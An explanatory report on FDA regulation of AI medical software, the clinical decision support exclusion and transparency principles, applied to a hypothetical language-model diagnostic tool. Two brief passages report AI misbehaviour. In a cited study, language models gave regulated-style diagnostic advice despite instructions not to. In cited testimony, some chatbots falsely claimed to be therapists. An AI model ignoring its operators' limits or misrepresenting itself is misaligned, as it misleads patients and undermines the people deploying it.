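# FDA principles on transparency, human oversight and security for AI medical software, and how they apply to language models used in diagnosis

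## How the FDA regulates medical software and what its guiding principles say

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, including programs that search brain scans for bleeding. The earliest device on the agency's list of AI-enabled products dates from 1995, and most of the products that followed do one narrow job on one kind of data. By contrast, a doctor or patient can describe symptoms in ordinary words to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and get back a list of possible diagnoses. The FDA has not yet settled how it will regulate products that do this.

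The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) have jointly published three short sets of guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The principles cover topics such as what users should know about a device, how well people perform when they work with it, and what happens to it after release. They are not legally binding. Much older device law determines whether a product needs the FDA's permission and what its maker must prove.

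### Medical devices and intended use

A medical device is a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and it may be software alone. The FDA judges intended use from the maker's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale, so the same program can be a device in one product and an ordinary consumer good in another.

The FDA has no authority over software that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition: programs for hospital administration, for healthy living unrelated to disease, for keeping patient records, and for moving or displaying certain data. It also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals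 recommendations and lets them independently review the basis for those recommendations.

The example tool is an imagined product. A company rents a language model from one of the large AI developers and builds a program around it that reads a person's symptoms and medical history and returns a ranked list of diagnoses with an urgency level. It sells one version to doctors and another to patients. The exclusion for decision support covers only advice to professionals, so it might apply to the doctors' version but cannot apply to the patients' version.

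### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Under a set of general controls, makers in every class must register with the agency, list their products, report adverse events and run a quality system. The class largely determines what a maker must show before selling a device.

Most AI-enabled devices have been Class II, and most reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a device already legally on sale, called the "predicate", and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent to it in intended use, technological characteristics and tested performance. This usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can go through a De Novo request instead, and if the FDA grants it, later makers can use that device as a predicate. Class III devices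 need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from expensive trials.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 devices. Six of the devices on the list date from 2015 and 335 from 2025.

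Mesko found no device on the list that runs on a language model or any other generative AI. In June, the Congressional Research Service had written more cautiously that the agency did not appear to have authorised such a device. In March 2026, the FDA gave breakthrough designation to a patient-facing generative AI application from the company RecovryAI. This status speeds up dealings with reviewers but does not permit sale. With so little precedent, the maker of the example tool would struggle to find a predicate, so it would probably need to use the De Novo route, or premarket approval if the FDA judged the risk high.

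About 96% of the listed devices were cleared as equivalents of older products, and some people are uncomfortable with this. *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), a law review article, examines why the FDA considers AI-enabled devices "substantially equivalent" to their predicates. A maker can get 510(k) clearance without showing that its device makes patients healthier, because the process compares the device with an older product. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical publications for every AI-enabled device cleared up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would miss tests that makers submitted privately to the FDA, so it understates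 how much testing is done.

### The total product life cycle

Under device law, the FDA evaluates a product at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same in use. A maker who wants to change it significantly generally files a new 510(k) or a supplement to an earlier approval. This process suits a hip implant but is a poor fit for software that its maker expects to update every few months.

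The FDA's response is to oversee the total product life cycle as a whole, from design through sale and updates to withdrawal. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper the agency wrote for its outside advisers, describes what this might mean for AI. The cycle runs from planning through data collection, model building, and verification and validation to deployment, followed by operation and monitoring, when the maker watches the product in use, fixes faults and issues updates. What the maker learns from this informs the next round of planning. The FDA wrote that it would develop its approach under its existing powers while exploring options that may need new ones.

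### Three joint documents

The three regulators published their first joint document in October 2021. MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) is the British edition of it. Its ten principles are these, in shortened form, with the four that bear most on language models in diagnosis in bold:

1. Draw on several kinds of expertise throughout the product's life.
2. **Follow good software engineering and security practice.**
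3. Use study participants and data that represent the intended patients.
4. Keep training data independent of test data.
5. Build reference datasets with the best available methods.
6. Fit the model's design to the available data and the intended use.
7. **Focus on the performance of the human-AI team.**
8. Test the device under clinically relevant conditions.
9. **Give users clear, essential information.**
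10. **Monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining.**

Each principle comes with only a few lines of explanation. On security, the regulators list "robust cybersecurity practices" among the fundamentals of design and do not elaborate. Where a model has a "human in the loop", principle 7 puts the emphasis on the user and the software together rather than on the model in isolation. Under principle 9, the most concrete, users should be told the intended use, performance for relevant subgroups of patients, the data behind the model, acceptable inputs and known limitations. They should also be told of updates and have a way to raise concerns with the developer. The heading of principle 10 is about monitoring, but the text below it calls only for deployed models to "have the capability to be monitored".

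The 2021 text named the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators working to align their rules, as a body that could continue the work. In January 2025 the forum issued its own version, also with ten principles.

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA added five principles on predetermined change control plans. Each plan lists changes that the manufacturer may later make without a new application, and the FDA authorises the plan along with the device. Under the principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, and transparent, and it should cover the device's whole life cycle.

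The third document, FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed in June 2024 and builds mainly on principles 7 and 9. The regulators define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the relevant people. Transparency includes explainability, the degree to which a person can understand how the device reached an output. They organize their advice under the headings who, why, what, where, when and how.

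### Law, guidance and suggestion

Manufacturers must follow statutes and regulations. The main statute is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress has amended many times. The regulation that most affects a company's daily work is the Quality Management System Regulation, which governs how a manufacturer designs and produces its devices and documents that work. The current version took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

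FDA guidance documents are advice on how the agency currently interprets the law and what it would like to see in an application. A company may satisfy the law in another way, but it would have to persuade the FDA that it has done so. The FDA also uses guidance to announce enforcement discretion, a decision not to enforce a requirement in stated circumstances. The agency can change its advice quickly. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that at the start of 2026 the FDA revised two digital health guidance documents without advance notice, freeing some wellness features and some decision support tools from device regulation.

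Guiding principles and discussion papers carry even less weight. The regulators describe the transparency principles as "intended as considerations", and a company can disregard them without breaking any rule.

The principles have no legal force, but they may overlap with laws that do, and the four in bold differ considerably in how much legal support they have. Security has the most, because a provision that Congress passed in 2022 requires the maker of a device that can connect to the internet to include in its application a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after release. Clear information overlaps with the rules on device labelling. Monitoring has partial support. Every maker must report adverse events, but Congress was unsure enough about the rest to order the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers over how AI devices perform after release. The principle on the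 human-AI team seems to have the least support. It relies on guidance about human factors, the study of how people use a product, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the guidance on what human factors information to put in an application as still unfinished.

Predetermined change control plans are unusual because Congress wrote them into the Act in 2022, a year before the regulators published their principles.

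### The January 2025 draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published a 67-page draft guidance on AI-enabled device software (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The guidance, which is still a draft, would bring much of this together in one document. It covers the whole life cycle of a device, with recommendations on transparency and bias and examples of what to submit. It also advises companies not to use "validation" in their applications to mean tuning a model, as AI developers often do. The FDA uses the word to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use.

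Comments closed on 7 April 2025. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the document on its B-list of guidance it intends to publish if resources permit. Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device centre, said in April 2026 that a final version was on the way, but the fiscal year ended on 30 September without one. The next day, the FDA placed it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, alongside a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). As of early December 2026, the FDA has not published a final version.

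The priority list sets out the FDA's aims, but the agency warns in *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development* that it often has to divert staff to reviewing applications or to urgent health matters. It has also agreed, again as resources permit, to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the close of comments and on all of them within five. It can do so by finalising a draft, withdrawing it, replacing it or reopening the comments. For this draft, those dates fall in April 2028 and April 2030.

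### How language models differ from earlier device software

The brain-scan program is a classifier that takes one type of image and returns one of a few fixed answers. Its maker can run it on a thousand scans with known diagnoses, count the errors, and expect the same count if the test is repeated, because the same scan produces the same answer each time. The FDA describes older models of this kind as "generally considered reproducible", even when nobody can fully explain them.

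A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to estimate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. It produces a reply one word or fragment at a time, adding each to the text before estimating the next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The FDA counts language models as generative AI and uses the term "GenAI-enabled device" for a device in which such a model is integral to the output or function.

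People can type anything into a product like the example tool. The FDA's illustration is a chatbot that takes laboratory results, vital signs and a free-text description of the patient's situation, and generates possible diagnoses. Its developers may never have seen a particular combination of these inputs, and no set of test cases can cover them all. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence of how well the product will perform on the next patient than it would be for a classifier.

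The output also varies. A language model usually picks among the likely fragments partly at random, so given the same history, it could rank a blood clot in the lung first on one run and a panic attack first on the next. The maker can reduce the randomness, but a small change in how the patient words the complaint may still reorder the list. Running each test case once is therefore not enough to establish how the tool behaves.

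The range of things one model can do may be the most basic difficulty for a regulator. Unless its maker prevents it, a tool for assessing chest pain will also discuss a rash or a drug dose. The FDA calls such general models foundation models, and it wrote in 2024 that loose control over their output can make it hard to confirm the limits of a device's intended use. If the agency cannot determine the intended use, it may have trouble assigning a risk class, and without a class it is unclear which requirements apply.

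Language models also produce false statements, usually called hallucinations, in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. Classifiers make mistakes too, but a wrong answer from a fixed set is easier to count than an invented test result in an otherwise sensible paragraph. The FDA singled out errors that look authentic to the user as a particular problem when care depends on accurate information.

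Finally, the company that sells the example tool did not build the model inside it. Foundation models and the medical applications that use them generally come from different companies, and the foundation model is typically not a medical device itself. Its developer may revise it often, for reasons unrelated to medicine, and a revision could change the tool's diagnoses even if the tool's maker has changed nothing.

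This arrangement makes two of the 2021 principles hard to meet. Principle 4 calls for test data independent of the training data, and principle 9 calls for a description of both. According to the FDA, the datasets used to train generative models are often so large that even the developers cannot know everything in them. A company that rents the model knows even less, and may be unable to rule out that its test cases were in the training text.

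### Consultation since 2024

The FDA took these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, which first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices over their life cycle. MedTech Dive reported that the committee met again in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, including chatbots used with or without a clinician's oversight. In April 2026 Tarver told a conference to look for "some initial thoughts" towards the end of the year. The FDA published them in August as a discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments until 19 October. The law firm Katten noted that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy.

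People disagree about whether existing law is adequate for AI devices. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the specific changes to its powers it would need to oversee these devices and report them to Congress. Some people want a separate framework for generative AI, such as one that treats it more like a health care provider than a device. According to the Congressional Research Service, others think the present law is flexible enough because the FDA can already exempt whole types of Class II devices from premarket notification. In October 2026 a US senator released draft legislation that would give the agency new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a news digest for regulatory professionals.

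## When a language model used for diagnosis is a medical device

The FDA can act only on products that meet the legal definition of a device, whether or not Congress gives it new powers over AI. The doctors' version of the example tool may fall outside that definition under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which excludes some decision support software for health professionals. A diagnostic program that fails any of the section's four conditions remains under device law.

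### The four conditions

The agency explains how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document. In plainer words than the statute's, the conditions are:

1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
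2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

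A health professional here is anyone licensed, registered or certified to give care, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and physical therapists. A clinic receptionist who used the example tool to sort callers would presumably not count.

Software can meet all four conditions and still be a device. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the statutory criteria for Class III, the high-risk class. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds that a particular software function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, the Secretary can also bring it back under device law by issuing an order after a comment period.

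### How the FDA reads the conditions

The four conditions do not limit how many diagnoses the software may suggest or how urgent the patient's problem may be. The FDA added those limits in guidance finalised in 2022. The news site Healthcare Dive reported that this followed scrutiny of a sepsis risk tool from Epic, a maker of electronic health records. The tool was widely used, but a study had found that it predicted sepsis poorly.

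Some critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argued in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that the agency was classifying tools by their analytical sophistication and data sources, when Congress had meant it to look at their clinical use. He also wrote that many makers of record systems had deliberately left out analytical features to avoid regulation.

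The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected version. In September, the agency's website still listed the January 2026 guidance as final.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA took the third condition to require a choice of options, so a program that named one diagnosis was a device. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnostic output fails this condition, but it now intends not to enforce the device rules (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the conditions. Such a program is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcement without action by Congress.

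In 2022 the FDA treated urgency as a reason to fail the third condition. It now considers urgency under the fourth, because a professional with a critical, time-sensitive decision to make is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA adds that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they are in a hurry. The correction of 29 January removed leftover references to urgency from the discussion of the third condition. Several examples at the end of the guidance still cite both conditions for urgent software, and all of them are still devices, so the move has probably changed few classifications.

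The guidance pairs examples of software that the FDA intends to leave alone with close relatives that it does not:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA keeps the software under oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
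| Drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself to produce the findings |
| Offers possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or a single one if the alternatives are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals |

Lawyers and doctors disagree about how much the FDA's January updates changed. The law firm Cooley called them incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, wrote that the FDA had relaxed key device requirements and pointed to generative AI tools that provide diagnostic suggestions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, also thought the changes were more than minor and found it unusual that the FDA had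 not asked for public comment first. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

Goodman and Morgan seem closer to being right about language models used in diagnosis. The edits to the text are small, but the last example in the left-hand column almost exactly describes the core function of the doctors' version of the example tool.

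### The example tool for doctors

Suppose a doctor enters the case of a 44-year-old woman who has heavy periods and has been tired and short of breath for two months. The tool lists iron-deficiency anaemia first, an underactive thyroid second and heart failure third, and it marks the case for investigation within a week.

A tool meets the first condition as long as the doctor enters only words and single test results. A written report that the patient's heart tracing showed atrial fibrillation is medical information, but the tracing itself is a pattern, and a tool that analysed it would be a device. A single blood glucose result is also acceptable, but a tool that analysed a stream of readings from a continuous monitor would be a device. Many rented models can interpret images as well as text, so the maker would have to block uploads of photographs and scans.

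A language model may not meet the second condition. The patient's symptoms and history clearly qualify, but for general medical information the FDA has in mind sources such as peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines, or material independently verified to a similar standard. A language model also draws on training text that nobody has checked in this way. In one of the agency's examples, a program that bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information whose origin can't be verified stays under FDA oversight. The maker could have the tool look up current guidelines and build its list from them, but the model's training would still influence what it wrote. The guidance does not settle whether that would be enough to meet the condition.

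A ranked list of diagnoses fits the third condition, since the FDA accepts a "prioritized list" of diagnostic options. The urgency level fits less clearly. "Investigate within a week" could pass as a suggested next step for the doctor to consider, but "Send to the emergency department now" looks much more like a directive, and the doctor has little time to check it. The FDA treats software as a device if it alerts a professional to a possible stroke or sepsis, or if it uses written heart-tracing reports and blood results to identify a possible heart attack. Neither kind of software has to analyze an image or a raw signal to be regulated as a device.

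The fourth condition also depends on what the maker discloses. The FDA gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The program is a device because the doctor cannot find out enough about the inputs, the datasets or the variables that drove a recommendation. The maker of this report's example tool would find the condition harder to meet, because it did not train the model it rents and cannot fully describe what went into it. The FDA allows makers to meet the condition in other ways, as long as the professional can actually review the basis for a recommendation.

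The doctors' version therefore has a plausible claim to the exclusion for non-urgent cases, but a weak one for emergencies. The law allows a product to have both device and non-device functions, and the FDA assesses the device functions. This works well when the functions have separate buttons, but is hard to apply to a tool with a single text box, where the doctor may not know whether a case is urgent until the tool answers.

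### The example tool for patients

The patients' version fails the third condition even if the model, the question and the answer are the same as in the doctors' version. According to the FDA, software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

Some consumer health software does not need FDA authorisation, because the agency has separate policies for low-risk wellness products and some mobile apps. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and it told MedTech Dive that the feature did not require a submission. The FDA's TEMPO pilot also lets some companies collect real-world data on their products without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. But a program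 that gives a patient a ranked list of diseases goes far beyond general wellness advice, and its maker should expect to need authorisation unless the FDA admits it to a programme like TEMPO.

### Search tools, note-takers and scans

The FDA's examples of non-devices include software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed publications, as long as it also meets the fourth condition. A search tool that only lists papers can meet that condition fairly easily. If a language model reads the papers and writes an answer, the doctor needs to be able to trace each recommendation to its source, which an invented citation would make impossible. The FDA treats a ranked list of depression treatments as a device partly because the doctor does not get the full reports of the studies behind it. It treats a similar list of cancer drugs as a non-device when the software provides the full study reports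 and notes which studies best match the patient.

A note-taking tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the record may not be a device. The FDA acknowledges this about documentation tools in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a firm that helps companies obtain clearance. Once the tool adds "consider pneumonia" to the draft, it has a second function, which has to meet the four conditions on its own. Whether it meets them depends a good deal on the form of the input. A suggestion based on the patient's words probably rests on medical information, but one based on the sound of the patient's cough does not, since the FDA lists software that diagnoses bronchitis from coughs as a device that analyses a signal.

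A model that reads scans is the clearest case of a device, because it fails the first condition even if it only gives the doctor a ranked list of possibilities. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are developing generative AI features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given both breakthrough designation, which it reserves for products it regulates. A language model that works only from the radiologist's written report would pass the first condition, but it could still be a device if, for example, it used the report to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a larger hospital.

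### General-purpose chatbots

Now suppose that a man with chest pain skips the medical tools and asks an ordinary chatbot what is wrong with him. The exclusion for decision support is no help to the chatbot's developer, because the man is not a health professional. The developer has to argue that the product was never a device in the first place. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The FDA regulates medical devices and has no general authority over AI.
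2. A product is a device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.
3. The developer intends the chatbot for general purposes, and its terms of use disclaim medical diagnosis.
4. If a user asks a medical question anyway, the user's choice does not change the developer's intention.
5. The chatbot is therefore not a medical device.

The first premise is largely undisputed. Innolitics quotes the discussion paper's statement that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The second premise is a fair summary of the law.

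A developer is most exposed on the third premise. A disclaimer is evidence of intent, but the FDA also considers the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, apply this reasoning to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health-focused version of its chatbot. They argue that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral to care, which makes it an unregulated medical device, and that the FDA should step in. Their case is stronger than a case against the ordinary chatbot would be, because a company that builds a product specifically for health questions can hardly claim that it didn't intend people to ask them.

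A chatbot's output may also undercut its developer's disclaimer. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the FDA's outside advisers in 2025 that some commercial chatbots generate false claims that they are therapists. It seems odd to judge a product by its disclaimer and ignore the output its users read in every conversation.

Objections to the fourth premise rest on foreseeable use. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, put misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. ECRI noted that the common chatbots are neither designed nor regulated for health care and sometimes give dangerous answers. Developers can foresee a use this common. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) go further for mental health in *If a therapy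 bot walks like a duck*. They want regulators to judge language models that provide therapy-like functions by what the models do, whatever their developers call them.

If foreseeable use were enough by itself, however, search engines and medical encyclopaedias would also be devices, and the FDA has never treated them that way. One reasonable reply is that a chatbot, unlike an encyclopaedia, can take a patient's history, ask follow-up questions and name the most likely cause of that patient's chest pain. But this is mainly an argument for changing the law. Under the current definition, the developer's case that its product is not a device looks fairly strong for a general-purpose chatbot and gets weaker with each feature aimed at health.

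According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview in practice. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the man with chest pain could get the same answer from the same underlying model through the patients' version of the example tool, which is a device, or through a general chatbot, which is not. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she sees commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

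### Instructions to stay outside the definition

A company that rents a model may not be able to stay within the exclusion just by instructing the model not to behave like a device. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, *npj Digital Medicine*, March 2025) found that, across a range of clinical scenarios, two popular language models readily produced the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. They did so even when the researchers had told them not to, and most often in simulated emergencies, according to *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, an article from Penn LDI, the health policy institute where Weissman is a senior fellow.

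The two models are now old, and current ones may follow such instructions better, so the study is a poor guide to how often a product on sale today would break them. It also doesn't show that the models were devices, because that legally depends on the maker's intent, and the researchers set up the scenarios. The study does show that a line in the instructions is weak evidence that a product will keep to its stated use. The maker of the example tool would have to test whether the finished product does so, using test cases that include many emergencies.

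If a doctor describes a patient with crushing chest pain, the safest output is an immediate warning of a possible heart attack, which is also the output most likely to make the tool a medical device. Suppressing such warnings to avoid regulation would make the product more dangerous. It would be better to accept device status for the urgent function and seek authorisation, though a small company may not have the money and time to do so.

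### What the August 2026 discussion paper leaves open

The law firm Covington explains in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper did not clarify the boundary between medical devices and other software, despite developers' hopes. The FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now spreading through health care may fall outside the focus of its oversight, but it doesn't say which ones. It also says that some agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, may be devices and others not, depending on what they do.

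Innolitics reports that, in the paper, the FDA takes the view that adding "talk to your doctor" to an output that directs a patient to act does not make the output less directive. The FDA makes this point about how risky a device is, which is a separate matter from whether a product is a device. Still, the agency may also give disclaimers little weight when deciding whether a product is a device.

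The FDA also declined to say whether the paper's ideas fit within its existing legal powers. Lenz (2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*) thinks the proposals for design and premarket review do, but the proposals for monitoring after release may need new authority. Formal policy could take a long time. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents years later.

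Companies are choosing to build products that avoid the question of whether a language model is a medical device. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by handling administrative work.

### Models built inside hospitals

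Some hospitals build AI tools for their own patients and never sell them. Weissman told Penn LDI that many academic medical centres are developing such tools, and that most consider them exempt because they believe the FDA oversees only firms that market products across state lines. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) also includes internally developed models among the clinical AI that often falls outside the agency's jurisdiction. The article defends a separate federal rule on certified health record software, which requires developers to disclose information about predictive tools whether or not the tools are devices. Without this rule, hospitals would lose one of the few checks on software outside the FDA's authority.

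Gottlieb, now at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in a *JAMA Health Forum* opinion article that Congress should create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating these systems as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

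The case for a separate regime is that a hospital knows its own patients and can monitor a tool in daily use. Owens told MedTech Dive that centres such as hers already examine AI tools closely, though she said people still disagree about who is responsible for maintaining their performance. A large teaching hospital may have the staff for this work, but many smaller hospitals do not, so the strength of the case would depend largely on whether other hospitals could use a model built at one centre.

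Language models also make it harder to decide what counts as building a model. A hospital that trains a sepsis predictor on its own records has clearly built one, but it is less clear whether a hospital has if it rents a general model, writes a page of instructions and connects it to its record system. That hospital has done much the same work as the company behind the example tool. If Congress regulated the hospital more lightly, it would need to explain why a company selling the same product should face stricter rules.

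## Transparency: what users should be told

The transparency principles that the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published in June 2024 are their fullest advice on what the maker of a diagnostic device should tell the doctors and patients who use it. The principles are not binding, but the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 gives them some weight. It repeats several of them almost word for word and connects them to labelling rules that makers must follow.

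### What transparency includes

The regulators define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device to the people concerned. That information covers the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, which means how the device reached an output or the basis for a decision or action. Explainability is how well that logic can be explained to a person.

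In the example, a doctor enters the 44-year-old woman's heavy periods, tiredness and breathlessness into the tool. If the label reports how often the tool recognises anaemia, the maker has been transparent about performance. A true statement that the tool ranked anaemia first because of her heavy periods would describe its logic. A maker can report how often the model's answers are wrong without knowing how it reaches them, so a device can be fairly transparent with almost no explainability.

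An application to the FDA contains far more than the public sees. The draft guidance advises makers to keep trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary. The developer of a foundation model might even give the FDA a confidential file that the tool's maker cannot read.

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. This helps researchers, but a patient with chest pain can't learn from the weights how often the tool misses heart attacks.

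### The regulators' six questions

The regulators say that information should reach the people who use the device, the patients who receive care with it, and others who make decisions about it, such as hospital administrators and insurers. *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Tazbaz, 2024) also lists payors among those who should get information that could affect risks and outcomes. The woman with heavy periods is therefore part of the audience, even if only her doctor sees the screen.

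Transparency matters mostly for safety. Clear information helps people weigh a device's risks and benefits, notice errors or declining performance, and identify bias. Doctors can also learn from it whether the maker intends the device to inform a professional's judgement or replace it. The regulators add that consistent information and openness about gaps can build trust and encourage adoption.

Their answer to what people should know is the longest:

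- the device's medical purpose, the conditions it addresses, and its intended users, settings and patients
- its inputs and outputs, its place in the workflow, and the effect its output should have on a professional's decisions
- its performance, benefits and risks, with summaries of clinical studies
- the machine learning method, and the data behind training and testing
- its logic, when this is available and easy to understand
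- known biases and failure modes, confidence intervals for the outputs, and patient groups that the data under-represent
- circumstances in which real inputs will not match the data that the maker used for development and testing
- how a hospital can run its own acceptance test before relying on the device
- plans for monitoring, reports of successes and failures, and the maker's approach to changes and vulnerabilities

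A confidence interval is a range around a measured figure that shows how far chance could have moved it. A tool that caught nine out of ten heart attacks and one that caught 900 out of 1,000 both have a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the first tool's interval is so wide that its figure is of little use.

The regulators suggest providing this information through the whole user interface, meaning everything a user sees, hears or touches. That includes training, packaging, alarms and on-screen text as well as the printed label. Software can also adapt what it displays to the person using it.

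People need different information at different times. A hospital needs detailed information before it buys a device. Users need notice when the maker updates the device or learns something new about it, and they may need a warning during a high-risk step or when the device receives a particular input. The example tool could display "tested only on adults" when a doctor enters a child's age, which would probably help more than the same warning in a manual.

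The maker should use human-centred design to decide how to inform users. This means studying users and their surroundings, trying out different approaches, and revising them. The maker should also match the level of detail to the audience and put the content in order of importance. Plain language suits some readers, while a specialist may need technical terms.

This advice is sensible but easy to satisfy. The regulators set no minimum for any item, and they describe most items as "good practice" or "helpful". A maker could publish a paragraph under each heading and still leave out the figure a doctor most needs.

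### Labels and model cards in the draft guidance

Device labelling must contain adequate directions for safe use by a layperson or, for a prescription device, by a licensed practitioner. In its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, FDA suggests that clear information about the model is one way to meet this requirement.

The suggested label is much more specific than the 2024 principles. It opens by stating that the device uses AI and explaining what the AI does. It then covers the inputs, what the output means, the degree of automation and, at a high level, the model's architecture. For both the development data and the test data, the FDA wants sources, study sites, sample sizes and how experts or tests established the right answer. It also wants the demographic make-up of the development data.

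Performance figures should come with confidence intervals and results for important subgroups, generally by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, site and equipment. As an example of a limitation, the FDA describes a disease with a rare presentation that only a few patients in the training data had. A doctor would want to know this when the device suggests the rare presentation as a diagnosis. Installation instructions may have to define ordinary words such as "sex", because a hospital might record sex at birth while the maker's data contain the sex that patients reported.

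Patients count as users if they operate the device, interpret its results or make decisions based on them. The patients' version of the example tool would therefore need its own material on use, risks and limitations, at a reading level that suits patients. If there is none, the FDA expects the maker to explain how patients will understand the device without it.

The FDA also offers makers an optional format called a model card, a short standard summary of a model. The agency's sample card has sections for the device and its version, intended use, performance and limitations, risk management, and development data. A maker can put the card in the label, the public summary of its application, or both. For cards shown on a screen, the FDA recommends sections that readers can expand one at a time.

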